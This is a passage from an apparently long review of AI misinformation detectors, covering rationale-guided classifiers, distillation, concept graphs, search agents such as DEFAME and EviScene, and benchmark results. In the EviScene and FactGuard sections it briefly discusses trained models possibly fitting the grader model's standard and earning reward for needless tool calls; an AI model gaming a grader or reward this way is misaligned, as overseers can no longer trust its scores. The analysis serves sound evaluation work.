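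Hu and colleagues then sorted GPT-3.5's reasons for 500 items from each language by hand. Most concerned the item's wording or common sense. For example, GPT-3.5 pointed out the urgent tone of a warning that nearly all of that year's cherries had maggots and correctly answered "fake". Some reasons (17% in Chinese, 24% in English) relied on facts the model recalled, and its verdicts were least accurate in these cases. It accepted a false report that China had just lowered the marriage age to 18, on the grounds that Chinese law already allowed this. Hu and colleagues suspected hallucination and left factual reasons out of what they built next.

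BERT and GPT-3.5 made different mistakes. Hu and colleagues combined BERT's verdict with two from GPT-3.5, one based on wording and one on common sense. Picking the right verdict whenever any of the three was right would have given a macro-F1 of 0.908 in Chinese and 0.878 in English. A simple majority vote gave 0.735 and 0.724, which is worse than BERT alone, so GPT-3.5's advice was useful only with a way to tell when to use it.

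### Weighing the advice

Their detector, ARG, learns to do this. GPT-3.5 writes one rationale about an item's wording and another from common sense. One copy of BERT turns the item into vectors, and a second copy does the same for the rationales. An attention step, which takes a weighted average of one set of vectors according to their relevance to another, then summarises the item in the light of each rationale. The classifier gives its verdict from the sum

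$$f = w_x\,x + w_t\,u_t f_t + w_c\,u_c f_c$$

where $x$ is a plain summary of the item, and $f_t$ and $f_c$ are the summaries guided by the wording and common-sense rationales. The weights $w$ are the same for every item, while $u_t$ and $u_c$ change with the item and the rationale. During training, another small network has to predict whether each of GPT-3.5's judgements was correct, which helps the system recognise bad advice.

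In ARG, the vectors averaged in $f_t$ and $f_c$ come from the news item, and the rationale only determines their weights. The rationale therefore largely affects which parts of the item the classifier emphasizes, and the classifier's output doesn't have to agree with the rationale's claims about those parts.

ARG reached 0.784 in Chinese and 0.790 in English, about three points above BERT. Joining the rationales to the item without this weighing gave roughly half the gain. Of the items that ARG got right and BERT got wrong, GPT-3.5 had misjudged about a fifth from both perspectives. If a website displayed the rationales as explanations for those items, readers would see a correct verdict beside two arguments against it.

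*FactGuard*, a 2025 news detector unrelated to the video agent of the same name, starts from another objection to these systems. They learn from advice that researchers know to be right or wrong, but nobody knows whether the advice on a new post is right. The classifier has to guess from how the advice is written, and fluent bad advice can look much like good advice.

### Keeping the benefit without the adviser

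ARG has to query GPT-3.5 about every item, so Hu and colleagues made a second version, ARG-D, by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce what a larger system computes. ARG-D reads only the news item. It learns to give the correct verdict and to match its summary vector to ARG's $f$ by minimising the squared difference between them. It scored 0.771 and 0.778, keeping more than half of ARG's gain over BERT. On the Chinese items, ARG-D matched the score of using ARG throughout when 23% of cases, selected based on ARG-D's confidence, were sent to ARG.

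*LLM-MRD* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends distillation to posts with pictures. During training, the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL comments on the text, the picture and the match between them. A separate model turns each comment into a vector, and a student with 358 million parameters learns to bring its features closer to those vectors. The student's accuracy on posts from the Chinese platform Weibo was 95.3%, compared with 90.2% for a version trained without the teacher. The gains on two other datasets were about four and five points. The student takes 17.2 milliseconds to judge a post.

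The student classifier gives no written reasons for its decisions on new posts, because Qwen2.5-VL's comments exist only for the training posts. It can still output how much weight it gave to the text, the picture and their combination.

### Three rationales and a gate

In *Toward Multimodal Fake News Detection by Multi-perspective Rationale Generation and Verification* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues keep using the language model's advice at run time and try to limit the damage from its mistakes. Their system, MMRGV, has four steps.

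1. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open multimodal model, writes three rationales. One covers the text (its source, dates, logic and tone), one covers whether the picture and text agree on time, place, people and events, and one looks for signs of tampering or of the picture's origin. Each ends in a judgement of real, fake or undetermined. The model also writes a caption for the picture.
2. Small pretrained encoders turn the news text, the caption, the picture and the rationales into vectors. Extra training brings the vector for a picture close to the vector for its rationale, but only where the rationale reached the right judgement.
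3. Attention relates each rationale to the part of the post it describes. A gate then gives each rationale a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies its vector by that number, so a rationale with a gate near 0 has almost no influence.
4. The system stacks the three gated vectors with a summary of the text. Several layers let each of the four vectors take in information from the others, and a classifier turns the result into a verdict.

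Chen and colleagues describe this as cross-verification that reconciles contradictions among the rationales, but the check is looser than that. Suppose that, for the Atami photograph, the text rationale describes a Nepalese flood as plausible and the picture rationale describes the roofs as Japanese. No step identifies the conflict or looks anything up. The two rationales are combined only as vectors in the fourth step, and the classifier learns from labelled posts which label such combinations usually have.

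Training also counts a rationale as correct whenever its judgement matches the post's label. If a rationale correctly judges a fake post but cites a shop sign that isn't in the picture, the gate learns to let it through. The mechanism can therefore keep bad advice from changing the verdict while still allowing hallucinated evidence into the explanation.

MMRGV seems to protect the verdict from Qwen2-VL's mistakes. On the Weibo test posts, it corrected more than 90% of Qwen2-VL's wrong judgements and reversed only about 2% of the right ones. The 90% is less striking than it sounds, because RoBERTa, a small text model working without advice, got 91.8% of all the Weibo posts right. A classifier that ignored Qwen2-VL would also have corrected many of its errors, though probably less than 91.8% of them, since the posts Qwen2-VL misjudged are likely to be harder than average.

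### What near-perfect scores are worth

The table gives the accuracies that Chen and colleagues report. The ARG results come from their own rerun with rationales from Qwen2-VL. CSFND is an earlier multimodal detector that takes no advice from a language model.

| Detector | Weibo | Twitter | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B, prompted only | 87.1% | 74.0% | 80.2% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 91.8% | 89.0% | 86.6% |
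| ARG, rerun | 87.0% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| CSFND | 89.8% | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| MMRGV | 96.6% | 99.7% | 87.7% |

The large model still performed worse than a small fine-tuned one on all three datasets. ARG performed worse than RoBERTa on Weibo, so advice can also lower accuracy, although that result comes from a rerun with different rationales, which may understate ARG's performance.

MMRGV's 99.7% on Twitter means about eight errors in some 2,800 test posts, and CSFND made about six. Chen and colleagues call the dataset saturated. It can no longer distinguish a good detector from a slightly better one, or show that advice helps, since CSFND did as well without any. A trained classifier can separate the true posts from the false almost completely, but not necessarily by detecting whether they are true. Chen and colleagues divided the posts at random rather than by date, so posts about the same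 event could appear in both training and test data, and a classifier could do well by recognising the event.

Hu and colleagues guarded against this by removing duplicates and testing on later items than those used in training. ARG's accuracy on the Weibo21 dataset was then 78.6%, while Zhou and colleagues report 95.9% for their student model. The student also uses the pictures, which must help, but the stricter test of ARG probably explains a good part of the 17-point gap. The lower figure is the better guide to accuracy on posts about new events.

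GossipCop is harder because only 22% of its items are fake, so a detector that called everything real would be 78% accurate. MMRGV missed 38% of the fakes and classified about five more posts correctly than ARG, out of nearly 2,500.

### Concepts that carry the computation

When a language model gives its advice as free text, it is unclear which part the classifier used. *Probabilistic Concept Graph Reasoning for Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses short questions, called concepts, such as "Does the text exaggerate the event?", and calculates the verdict from the answers. The idea comes from concept bottleneck models, which predict human-readable properties and then derive the answer from them, so a person can correct a property and see how the answer changes.

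The large model proposes the concepts during training. The system logs the posts it gets badly wrong, groups similar ones and gives typical cases to GPT-5. GPT-5 explains why each case misleads and turns the pattern into a general question. This process runs for at most six rounds, with up to five new questions in each. Automatic filters discard a question if its wording is close to that of an existing question, if its answers nearly duplicate those of another question, or if the answer is almost always yes or almost always no.

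The surviving concepts form a graph with several layers. The system links two concepts in neighbouring layers according to how close they are in meaning, how often they are probable for the same posts, and whether one logically implies or contradicts the other. For each post, it estimates a probability $p_i$ for every concept and combines the estimates along the links:

$$\hat{p}_i = \lambda p_i \cdot (1-\lambda) \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \alpha_{ij}\, p_j$$

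$\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of more abstract concepts linked to concept $i$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on each link, and $\lambda$ balances a concept's own probability against those of the concepts above it. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, one very low value can lower every value that depends on it. The value at the bottom of the graph gives the verdict.

In a worked example, a post's text refers to a video, but its image is a photograph. The concept "right context" therefore gets a probability of only 0.08. With an attention weight of 0.93, it passes about 0.07 on to the next concept. The final score is 0.21, which classifies the post as fake.

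This explanation is arguably more faithful than a paragraph a model writes alongside its verdict, because the system multiplied these probabilities to get its answer. Anyone can change the 0.08 to 0.9 and calculate the new result, whereas the words "the context is wrong" in a generated explanation may have had no effect on the verdict.

But the guarantee covers only the numbers, and the words attached to them can mislead. Some of the datasets label broad types of manipulation, but they otherwise contain no answers to GPT-5's questions. Training rewards correct verdicts and keeps the concepts distinct. Each concept's probability also draws on features of the whole picture and the whole text. So if tabloid layout predicts the label, a concept called "exaggeration" could come to respond to that layout, and the graph would still show it as exaggeration.

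The system can also misjudge a concept for a particular post, even when the concept means what its name suggests. Like MIC, it has no search tool, so it might well give the Atami photograph a high probability of being in the right context. The graph would then show exactly how that mistake led to the verdict "real". Even a correctly detected concept can be a bad reason for a verdict. Many true posts describe a video but show a still picture, so the mismatch in the worked example is weak evidence that the post is false, even if the graph reports it faithfully.

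The formula also makes the graph harder to read. If a concept has two parents, both certain and with equal attention, the product over its parents is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With one certain parent, the product is 1. A low value may therefore reflect the number of parents rather than doubt about the post.

Yang and colleagues report accuracies between 80.2% and 84.3% on three benchmarks, six to eight points above the best earlier detector. They also report 57% to 60% for GPT-5 without task-specific training. That looks too low, since TRUST-VL's developers measured 83.9% for the older o1 on MMFakeBench, one of the same benchmarks. The two studies used different test samples and perhaps different prompts, but the reported lead over general models is still weak evidence that the new detector is better.

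### A small detector with no adviser

A classifier can also be small and accurate without any written advice. *A Parameter-Efficient Three-Branch Architecture for Multimodal Misinformation Detection with Limited Annotations* (Cardullo, Teglia and Amerini, 2025) presents one for the DGM4 task of spotting altered faces and captions. It is trained with labels for each post, without the boxes around altered faces or marks on altered words that are expensive to produce.

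Cardullo and colleagues' model has three branches. One encodes the picture, another encodes the text, and the third is BLIP, an existing model that scores how well pictures and texts match. They keep BLIP's weights fixed and train the other two branches to align with it, so BLIP partly serves as an adviser, but through vectors rather than sentences. Without BLIP, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 71.0%. They also trained four copies of the model on posts from four different news outlets, averaged the copies' weights and continued training from the average.

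The resulting detector has 89 million trainable parameters, compared with 228 million for HAMMER, the original detector for this task. When both were trained without boxes and marked words, it was 3.6 points more accurate than HAMMER. On VERITE, a set of real out-of-context posts, it scored 79.6%, compared with 73.8% for the much larger TRUST-VL. These two scores may not be directly comparable. The detector's F1 of 83.5% at that accuracy means that more than half of the test posts were of one class, and the rivals' figures match those TRUST-VL's developers reported for their own sample of 400 posts.

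It outputs only a real-or-fake label and the type of manipulation. Cardullo and colleagues found that it made most of its mistakes on text because it had no outside knowledge to check names and events against.

### What the user gets for the trade

The adviser design gives steadier verdicts, because a classifier trained on labelled posts can override a large model's mistakes. However, it takes little compute only after distillation. MMRGV needs three rationales and a caption from a 72-billion-parameter model for every post, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use in real time. ARG-D and the student model of Zhou and colleagues avoid that computation but don't explain their verdicts in words.

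When a verdict comes with a rationale, a different model wrote it before the classifier decided, and the classifier may have made little use of it. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of MMRGV's three rationales, accuracy on Weibo fell by 0.8 to 1.3 points. On GossipCop, removing the rationale about the picture left macro-F1 almost unchanged. Either the remaining rationales made up for the missing one or the classifier relied mostly on the post.

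The problem remains when one model writes both the verdict and the explanation. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) deleted the steps of text-only explanations one at a time and measured how probable the verdict remained. Even when the verdict was correct, about 43% of the steps had lowered its probability. When a language model advises a separate classifier, its reasons can openly contradict the classifier's verdict. A platform could hide this by showing only the rationales that agree with the classifier, but those rationales may have had no part in producing the verdict.

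## Detectors that look for evidence before they judge

Most of the detectors described so far judge a post from its contents and what their models learned in training. That is not enough for the flood post, because the flood happened after the models were trained. Without a search, a model can only judge whether the caption sounds plausible and matches the photograph, and this caption does both.

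In *DEFAME*, Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2025) measured how this gap affects accuracy. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, so they built ClaimReview2024+, a set of 300 English claims from fact-checking articles that appeared between 1 November 2023 and 18 January 2025. Each claim has one of four verdicts (supported, refuted, misleading or not enough information), and 140 come with an image. Without search, GPT-4o got 35.2% of the claims right, and only 31.4% when told to reason step by step. Answering "refuted" every time would have scored 43%, because that is the correct verdict for 129 of the claims. Some of the errors were answers of "not enough information", which is reasonable for a model that can't look anything up but counts as wrong where fact-checkers reached a verdict.

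One claim correctly described the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, being dragged into a car after a gunman shot him in May 2024. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, refuted the claim because it had no evidence. The same model with search tools found reports from CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera and answered "supported". A platform that relied on the version without search would flag true posts about breaking news.

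### DEFAME: six stages and four tools

The system with search tools is DEFAME. It needs no training of its own. It takes a general multimodal model, GPT-4o in the main version, through six stages and keeps a running report that the model rereads each time. With the flood photograph and its caption, the stages would go roughly like this:

1. Plan. The model proposes a short list of tool actions. For this post, it might choose a reverse image search on the photograph, a web search for the flood and an estimate of where the photograph was taken.
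2. Execute. DEFAME runs the tools. Web search returns the top three pages for a text query, image search returns up to three pages with pictures that match a text query, and reverse image search returns up to three pages that contain the same picture. The fourth tool, GeoCLIP, is a separate model that estimates which countries a photograph most likely comes from. DEFAME then downloads the text and pictures of each page.
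3. Summarise. The model writes a short summary of each result into the report, or returns "NONE" if the result is irrelevant. One summary might read that the photograph appears in July 2021 reports about Atami.
4. Develop. The model reasons through the claim step by step from the report and marks anything still missing. Here it would put together a real flood in Nepal and a photograph five years older.
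5. Verdict. The model picks a label from a fixed list. If it picks "not enough information", DEFAME goes back to the planning stage with the report so far, for at most three rounds in all.
6. Justify. The model condenses the report into a short explanation with links.

The reasoning in the fourth stage can influence the verdict, but the justification can't, because DEFAME writes it after reaching the verdict. A reader in a hurry will probably read only the justification, although the full report is available. Both the reasoning and the justification can still misstate a page that DEFAME found.

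DEFAME skips the major fact-checking websites and, when the claim's date is available, discards pages that appeared after the claim. The benchmark claims come from fact-checkers, so the system could otherwise copy the answer. These exclusions imitate the first hours after a post appears, when there is usually no fact-check to find. A newsroom using the system would want it to read any that do exist, such as The Quint's article about the Nepal footage.

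Braun and colleagues ran DEFAME and the two versions of GPT-4o three times on each of four benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Contents | GPT-4o, no search | GPT-4o, step by step | DEFAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | text claims | 62.1% | 61.0% | 70.5% |
| MOCHEG | text claims | 53.7% | 49.7% | 59.2% |
| VERITE | pictures with captions | 78.7% | 80.0% | 83.9% |
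| ClaimReview2024+ | recent claims, nearly half with pictures | 35.2% | 31.4% | 69.7% |

Search nearly doubled accuracy on the recent claims and added five to eight points on the other three benchmarks. Those benchmarks are older, and GPT-4o may have seen some of their claims, or articles debunking them, in training, which would raise the score it gets without search. On AVeriTeC, DEFAME searched the benchmark's own fixed collection of pages instead of the open web. Two thirds of the items in VERITE are false, so a detector that always answered "false" would be right 66% of the time.

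Braun and colleagues also removed the tools one at a time. Web search mattered most for text claims, and removing it lowered accuracy on MOCHEG from 59.2% to 42.0%. Reverse image search mattered most for pictures, and removing it lowered accuracy on VERITE from 83.9% to 73.7%. GPT-4o scored higher than that on VERITE with no tools, so the remaining tools seem to have done some harm. The team examined 119 wrong verdicts and found an error that may explain why. DEFAME sometimes answered "supported" as soon as it found any image matching the text of the claim, even if it was a different image. With the flood post, an image search for the Nepal flood would return genuine photographs of it, and a model that didn't compare them with the posted image could take them as confirmation.

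The most common error in that sample was confusing similar labels, such as "refuted" and "misleading", which is a less serious error. In other cases, DEFAME did not find enough evidence in three rounds of searching, often because the evidence was in a video or on a site that it could not open. In several cases, the benchmark's label was wrong and DEFAME was right.

Searching again for more evidence raised scores by 6.4 points on ClaimReview2024+ and 11.5 on MOCHEG, but by only about one on VERITE. When a photograph is used out of context, the first reverse image search usually finds the source if any search will.

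Search doesn't make up for a weak model. DEFAME scored 47.7% on ClaimReview2024+ with GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4o. With the open 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-OneVision it scored 32.6%, less than GPT-4o scored without search. LLaVA-OneVision often failed to write its output in the format the next stage needed.

### EviScene: one model chooses each step

DEFAME fixes the order of the stages but lets the model choose the tools. In *EviScene* (October 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues drop the stages and train a single model to decide what to do next after each result.

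Their task also differs from DEFAME's. The system receives a picture with no caption and must decide whether the facts support the situation shown. The Atami photograph on its own would be "supported", because that mudslide happened, but it would be "refuted" with "Nepal, August 2026" printed across it.

The benchmark, EviLens, has 10,174 pictures, of which 3,114 are supported and 7,060 refuted. Image generators produced 8,246 of them from written specifications, and the rest come from the web. The refuted ones have twelve types of error, including a meeting that never took place, a wrong number on a scoreboard and a wrong venue. Two experts reviewed each picture and a third settled disagreements. Because 2,073 of the generated pictures show things that really happened, a detector can't rely on signs of AI generation to identify the refuted ones, as it could in MIC-Bench, where only the inconsistent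 pictures were AI-made.

#### The investigation loop

At step $t$, the model has the picture $x$ and a history $H_t$, which contains the short reasoning $r$, the tool action $a$ and the tool's result, called an observation, from every earlier step. The model writes the next reasoning and action together, $(r_t, a_t) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, H_t)$. The software then runs the tool and adds the result to the history. This continues until the model stops or has used 24 actions. The model then writes a verdict and an explanation that cites the observations it relies on.

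The model must reason in a fixed form, stating what the last result established, which one fact is still open, and what the next action should clarify. It can choose from thirteen tools. Some inspect the picture, for instance by reading its text or enlarging a region. Others search the web by text or by image, open pages, or compare the picture with one from the search. Most tools have their own usage limits, such as 16 text searches and two reverse image searches per picture.

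Given the captioned flood photograph, the model might first read the printed words and then run a reverse image search. If that returned a 2021 page about Atami, its instructions would not let it rely on the title alone, because they treat search results as leads until the model has opened the page or compared the pictures. They also say that an empty search doesn't prove a picture false, and that signs of AI generation are no reason to call it false. Like DEFAME, EviScene blocks fact-checking websites.

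#### Training on reviewed investigations

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion parameters, on investigations carried out by a much larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-397B. The larger model investigated the training pictures with the same tools, making up to three attempts at each. A reviewing step kept an investigation only if it was complete and its observations supported its final report. This left 4,872 investigations from 8,647 pictures.

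The small model then learned to reproduce these investigations token by token. Training gave tokens in tool calls and final reports twice the weight of tokens in the reasoning. It gave no weight to tool results, so the model could read them but did not learn to write them. This is a sensible precaution, because learning to predict the text of search results would in effect train the model to make them up.

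#### Training on its own corrected decisions

The next stage uses the small model's own mistakes. A frozen copy of the model runs new investigations. When one fails, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash looks for the earliest wrong decision that could have gone differently and writes a short hint about procedure. The hint must not reveal the answer or name an exact search. For example, if the model ran five searches for news of the Nepal flood but never checked where the picture came from, the hint might be to establish when the scene was first recorded. The frozen copy then continues from that point with the hint. Gemini accepts the result only if the decision is now right and the final report is correct and supported by the tool results.

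Training then teaches the model to make the corrected decision without the hint, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{d}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{v} \bar{q}_{d,\ell}(v)\,\log p_\theta(v \mid c_d, u_{d,<\ell})$$

Here $d$ runs over the accepted decisions and $\ell$ over the positions in the text $u_d$ of each decision. At each position, $v$ runs over the 20 tokens that the hinted copy rated most probable, and $\bar{q}$ gives their probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The context $c_d$ leaves out the hint. The loss is small when the model, without the hint, gives those tokens the probabilities that the copy gave them with it. Wang and colleagues mix in decisions from successful investigations to preserve what the model already does well.

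#### Results

The test set has 1,527 pictures, 377 supported and 1,150 refuted. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported pictures that a system labels correctly and the share of refuted pictures that it labels correctly. The Strict Evidence Sufficiency Rate (SESR) is the share of all pictures for which the system gives the correct verdict and states enough grounds in its response to justify it. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged the grounds against reference material that the systems could not see. In the table, a system "judging directly" sees only the picture.

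| Model | Balanced accuracy, judging directly | SESR, judging directly | Balanced accuracy, as agent | SESR, as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.87 | 3.67 | 78.13 | 50.49 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.64 | 9.10 | 81.57 | 42.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.58 | 5.57 | 62.42 | 32.68 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.68 | 6.68 | 71.72 | 43.29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 65.70 | 1.70 | 72.34 | 42.89 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reviewed investigations only | – | – | 78.81 | 50.49 |
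| Qwen3.5-9B, both training stages | – | – | 79.05 | 52.26 |

Investigating before judging improved the models' reasons for their verdicts far more than the verdicts themselves. GPT-5.5 gained about two points of balanced accuracy and 47 points of SESR. Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy did not improve, while its SESR rose from 5.57 to 32.68. DEFAME's large gain on ClaimReview2024+ doesn't recur here, perhaps because newer models recognise more of the events and some of the errors in EviLens, such as physically impossible scenes, are visible without a search.

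Training mainly improved the small model's accuracy on true pictures. Before training, it labelled 93.48% of refuted pictures correctly but only 51.19% of supported ones, as if it treated a lack of confirmation as a refutation. After it learned from the reviewed investigations, its accuracy was 81.22% on refuted pictures and 76.39% on supported ones. The later stage, which used the corrected decisions, added 0.24 points of balanced accuracy and 1.77 points of SESR, but lowered macro-F1 by one point. The SESR gain amounts to 27 pictures, so some of it may be due to chance.

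The SESR figures need careful interpretation. As a direct judge, GPT-5.5 had no tools and was instructed to give a core fact, a verdict and a reason, so it had no sources to cite. A response could still earn credit by stating the decisive fact from memory, but few did. An SESR of 3.67 therefore means that the grounds were missing or too thin, not that GPT-5.5 invented reasons for the other 96% of pictures. The jump from 3.67 to 50.49 also partly reflects that only the agent had to write a report with citations.

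The other reason is that Gemini 3.7 Flash was both the grader and, during the second stage of training, the model that decided which corrected investigations were good enough to learn from. The trained model may have learned to meet Gemini's standard for sufficient grounds as well as to investigate better. This can't explain much of the improvement over the untrained agent, since most of it came in the earlier stage. But the small model's whole lead over GPT-5.5 came in the second stage, before which both had an SESR of 50.49. It is safer to conclude that a trained model of nine billion parameters matches GPT-5.5 as an investigator on this benchmark.

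The fully trained model has the best SESR, which corresponds to 798 pictures. The class-by-class results imply that it gave about 1,199 correct verdicts, so about a third of those came without sufficient grounds. The proportion is nearly the same for GPT-5.5 as an agent.

#### What the tools contribute

Wang and colleagues then disabled one group of external tools at a time in the fully trained model.

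| Tools available | Balanced accuracy | SESR |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.05 | 52.26 |
| No text search of the web | 74.37 | 35.89 |
| No image search or reverse image search | 74.52 | 40.01 |
| No opening of pages or comparing of pictures | 76.55 | 46.04 |

Every removal lowered SESR more than accuracy. The last row is odd because an agent that can't open pages still has an SESR of 46.04. Search results include short extracts, which may often contain the decisive fact. The grader compares the agent's stated reasons with its reference material and accepts other routes to the same conclusion, so a correct fact taken from a search extract can pass.

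The trained agent did about as well on pictures from the web (77.21 balanced accuracy, 50.17 SESR) as on generated ones. It also beat the untrained agent on pictures generated by GPT Image 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite, which had produced none of its training pictures.

### Searching once and judging once

A much simpler design than an agent that takes up to 24 actions did respectably in a public competition. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the competition in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*. Annotators took the dataset's 1,297 claims with images from fact-checking articles, and 352 of the claims form the test set. Systems had to label each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence, submit up to ten pieces of evidence with their web addresses, and write a justification.

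The organisers supplied a store of pages for each claim so that teams would not have to pay for searches. Each store contained the pages the annotators had used, mixed with irrelevant ones. Some of the irrelevant pages looked relevant because they came from queries with altered names, dates and events.

A correct verdict earned credit only if the system had also found enough of the annotators' evidence. A language model, Gemma-3-27B, compared the two sets of evidence and calculated the share that the system had found. If this share was below 0.3, the claim scored zero. Because 78.1% of the test claims are refuted, a system could get most verdicts right by answering "refuted" every time, but it would score nothing without evidence.

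Ullrich and Drchal (2026) came third with the system they describe in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*. It has no planning and no loop:

- A text search picks the 20 passages in the store closest to the claim and narrows them to seven that don't repeat each other.
- Google Lens runs one reverse image search per picture. The system drops pages that appeared after the claim or that it cannot read, and keeps the first nine.
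- GPT-5.1 receives everything in one call. It writes up to ten questions with answers, each citing a numbered source, and then gives a verdict and a justification, for little more than a cent in model fees per claim.

This system scored 0.35, against 0.1136 for the organisers' baseline and 0.5455 for the winning team, HUMANE. The more elaborate baseline generated five questions, chose how to answer each one, and passed the answers to separate steps for the verdict and the justification. But the baseline ran on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the result doesn't show that a single call is better than several.

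The difference between first and third place probably has a lot to do with access to evidence. Many pages in the store were empty or contained only menus and cookie notices, so HUMANE reloaded them with a browser tool. This gave it 24.4% more text about the claims and 15.7% more about the pictures. Its evidence score was 0.54, against 0.33 for Ullrich and Drchal. They lost many reverse image search results because Facebook and Instagram block automated reading, and Google Lens often returned nothing for older claims or graphic pictures.

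The score also depends on how the system presents its evidence. With the same searches, Ullrich and Drchal's system scored 0.31 on the development set when it submitted only its answers as evidence and 0.39 when it joined each answer to its question. They did not test the system without reverse image search, so the contribution of that search is unknown.

AVerImaTeC scores can't be compared with SESR, even though both require evidence. An AVerImaTeC system loses credit if it proves its case with sources the annotators didn't use, whereas SESR accepts any sufficient grounds.

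### Videos

The original Nepal post was a video, so a detector must also decide which seconds to examine. *Pioneering Explainable Video Fact-Checking with a New Dataset and Multi-role Multimodal Model* (Niu, Xu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) describes 3MFact, an early system for fact-checking videos. Like DEFAME, it uses only prompting. One model turns the video and seven still frames into a text description. Another, GPT-4o-mini, uses the claim and the description to assess whether there is enough information and gives a confidence score. If the score is 0.93 or lower, it generates a question, which the system answers by running the video model on the footage or searching the web. The cycle runs at most three times before the final verdict.

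3MFact correctly judged 79.63% of 433 claims about videos that the fact-checking site Snopes had reviewed, compared with 69.98% without web search. The video model MiniCPM-V 2.6 on its own got 62.73%, about what a system would score by calling every claim false. The paper mentions no filter to keep Snopes's own articles out of the search results. If the search returned them, some of the ten-point gain would come from finding Snopes's verdict.

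*FactGuard*, the video agent from February 2026, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learns when to use its tools. After first processing the video, transcript and title, the model either answers or calls a tool. One tool searches the web for facts, and the other samples frames from a segment of the video the model chooses. The model then reasons again with the result and gives its verdict.

GRPO training adds a bonus if the model used a tool and got the verdict right, and a penalty if it used a tool and got the verdict wrong. Verdicts reached without a tool get neither. This is meant to discourage needless calls, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the evidence changed the verdict, so a pointless search still earns the bonus on an easy post that the model would have judged correctly anyway. On a hard post, where a search is most useful, the model risks the penalty.

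FactGuard works reasonably well. On the most recent 15% of videos in three datasets, it reached accuracies of 79.3%, 75.3% and 83.0%, one to four points ahead of the best earlier trained model. Removing the reward for tool use lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on the first dataset, FakeSV, and by 0.6 on the second, FakeTT. Giving the untrained Qwen model tools raised its accuracy on FakeSV only from 55.6% to 57.6%, so almost all of the improvement came from training. When the developers skipped the worked examples and went straight to GRPO, the model increasingly answered without using tools.

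The training can also penalize false alarms and missed fakes differently. Penalizing false alarms twice as heavily raised precision on FakeSV from 82.2% to 83.2% but lowered recall from 80.6% to 75.0%. A platform that removes posts automatically might accept that tradeoff, but a fact-checking desk looking for leads probably would not.

Neither paper describes a reverse image search on frames from the video, which is how The Quint traced the first Nepal clip to Atami. A text search for the caption would find reports of a real flood but wouldn't show that the clip came from somewhere else.

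### Whether forgery detectors help

An agent can call any program, including a forgery detector, a classifier that looks for traces of editing or AI generation in the pixels. In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding one helps. They built a fact-checking system in which a multimodal model tries many sequences of tool calls, scores them and extends the promising ones. One model then uses the evidence to write the case against the claim, another writes the case for it, and a third decides. In a second version, the evidence included the forgery detector's label and confidence from the start.

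The extra evidence lowered the system's F1 from 0.81 to 0.74 on MMFakeBench, which mixes several kinds of falsehood, and from 0.55 to 0.51 on DGM4, the set of altered faces and captions. The best F1 from any of the five forgery detectors working alone was 0.53 on MMFakeBench and 0.49 on DGM4. Most of the false posts in MMFakeBench contain no visible alteration, so the detector correctly finds nothing wrong with the picture, and the system counts this as evidence that the post is true. On DGM4 many pictures are altered, but the changes are often too small for these detectors to find. The flood post would mislead the system in the same way as the MMFakeBench posts, because its photograph is authentic.

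D-SECURE, by Amarasinghe and colleagues, tries to avoid this by limiting what the forgery detector can do. It runs DEFAME first, with a 7-billion-parameter model instead of GPT-4o. If DEFAME refutes the post, that verdict stands. Otherwise HAMMER, the detector built for DGM4, examines the post and can change the verdict to refuted if it finds an alteration. In a second version, a language model receives both systems' outputs and the result of these rules, and makes the final decision. The table gives accuracy at telling true posts from false ones.

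| Test set | HAMMER | DEFAME (7B model) | Combined by rules | Combined by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM4 (altered faces and captions) | 90.7% | 64.1% | 93.6% | 82.4% |
| DGM4+ (mismatched backgrounds) | 18.1% | 78.2% | 82.0% | 86.0% |
| VERITE (pictures out of context) | 41.8% | 62.7% | 61.6% | 69.4% |
| Fakeddit (Reddit posts) | 58.1% | 79.2% | 74.7% | 78.1% |

The combination looks better on the first three sets, at least with the better of the two methods for each, but the evidence is weak. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a correct answer in these tests, so a system that always gave it would have scored 100%, and they note that DEFAME often defaulted to it. Eight of the nine equal-sized categories in their DGM4 sample contain an alteration, so calling every post altered would score 89%. HAMMER, which was trained on this dataset, did only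 slightly better. On VERITE, the gain of 6.7 points is smaller than DEFAME's reported variation of ±9.2 points.

The choice of general model mattered more than the forgery detector. On ClaimReview2024+, where only exact matches counted, the best combination reached 47.7%, while DEFAME with GPT-4o and no forgery detector had reached 69.7%.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable answer in *MM-VeriAgent*, because they tested each tool before letting the agent use it. They gave GPT-5-mini 300 altered or generated pictures and 300 genuine ones from MMFakeBench's training data, and it classified 66% correctly without tools. They kept a forgery detector only if it beat that figure. Three specialised detectors did, with 94%, 91% and 86%, while an older one, UnivFD, scored 31%, worse than guessing. In a similar test on pictures that don't match their text, HAMMER scored 49% against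 GPT-5-mini's 53%, so they left it out. Forgery detectors evidently vary so much in quality that whether they help depends on the detector.

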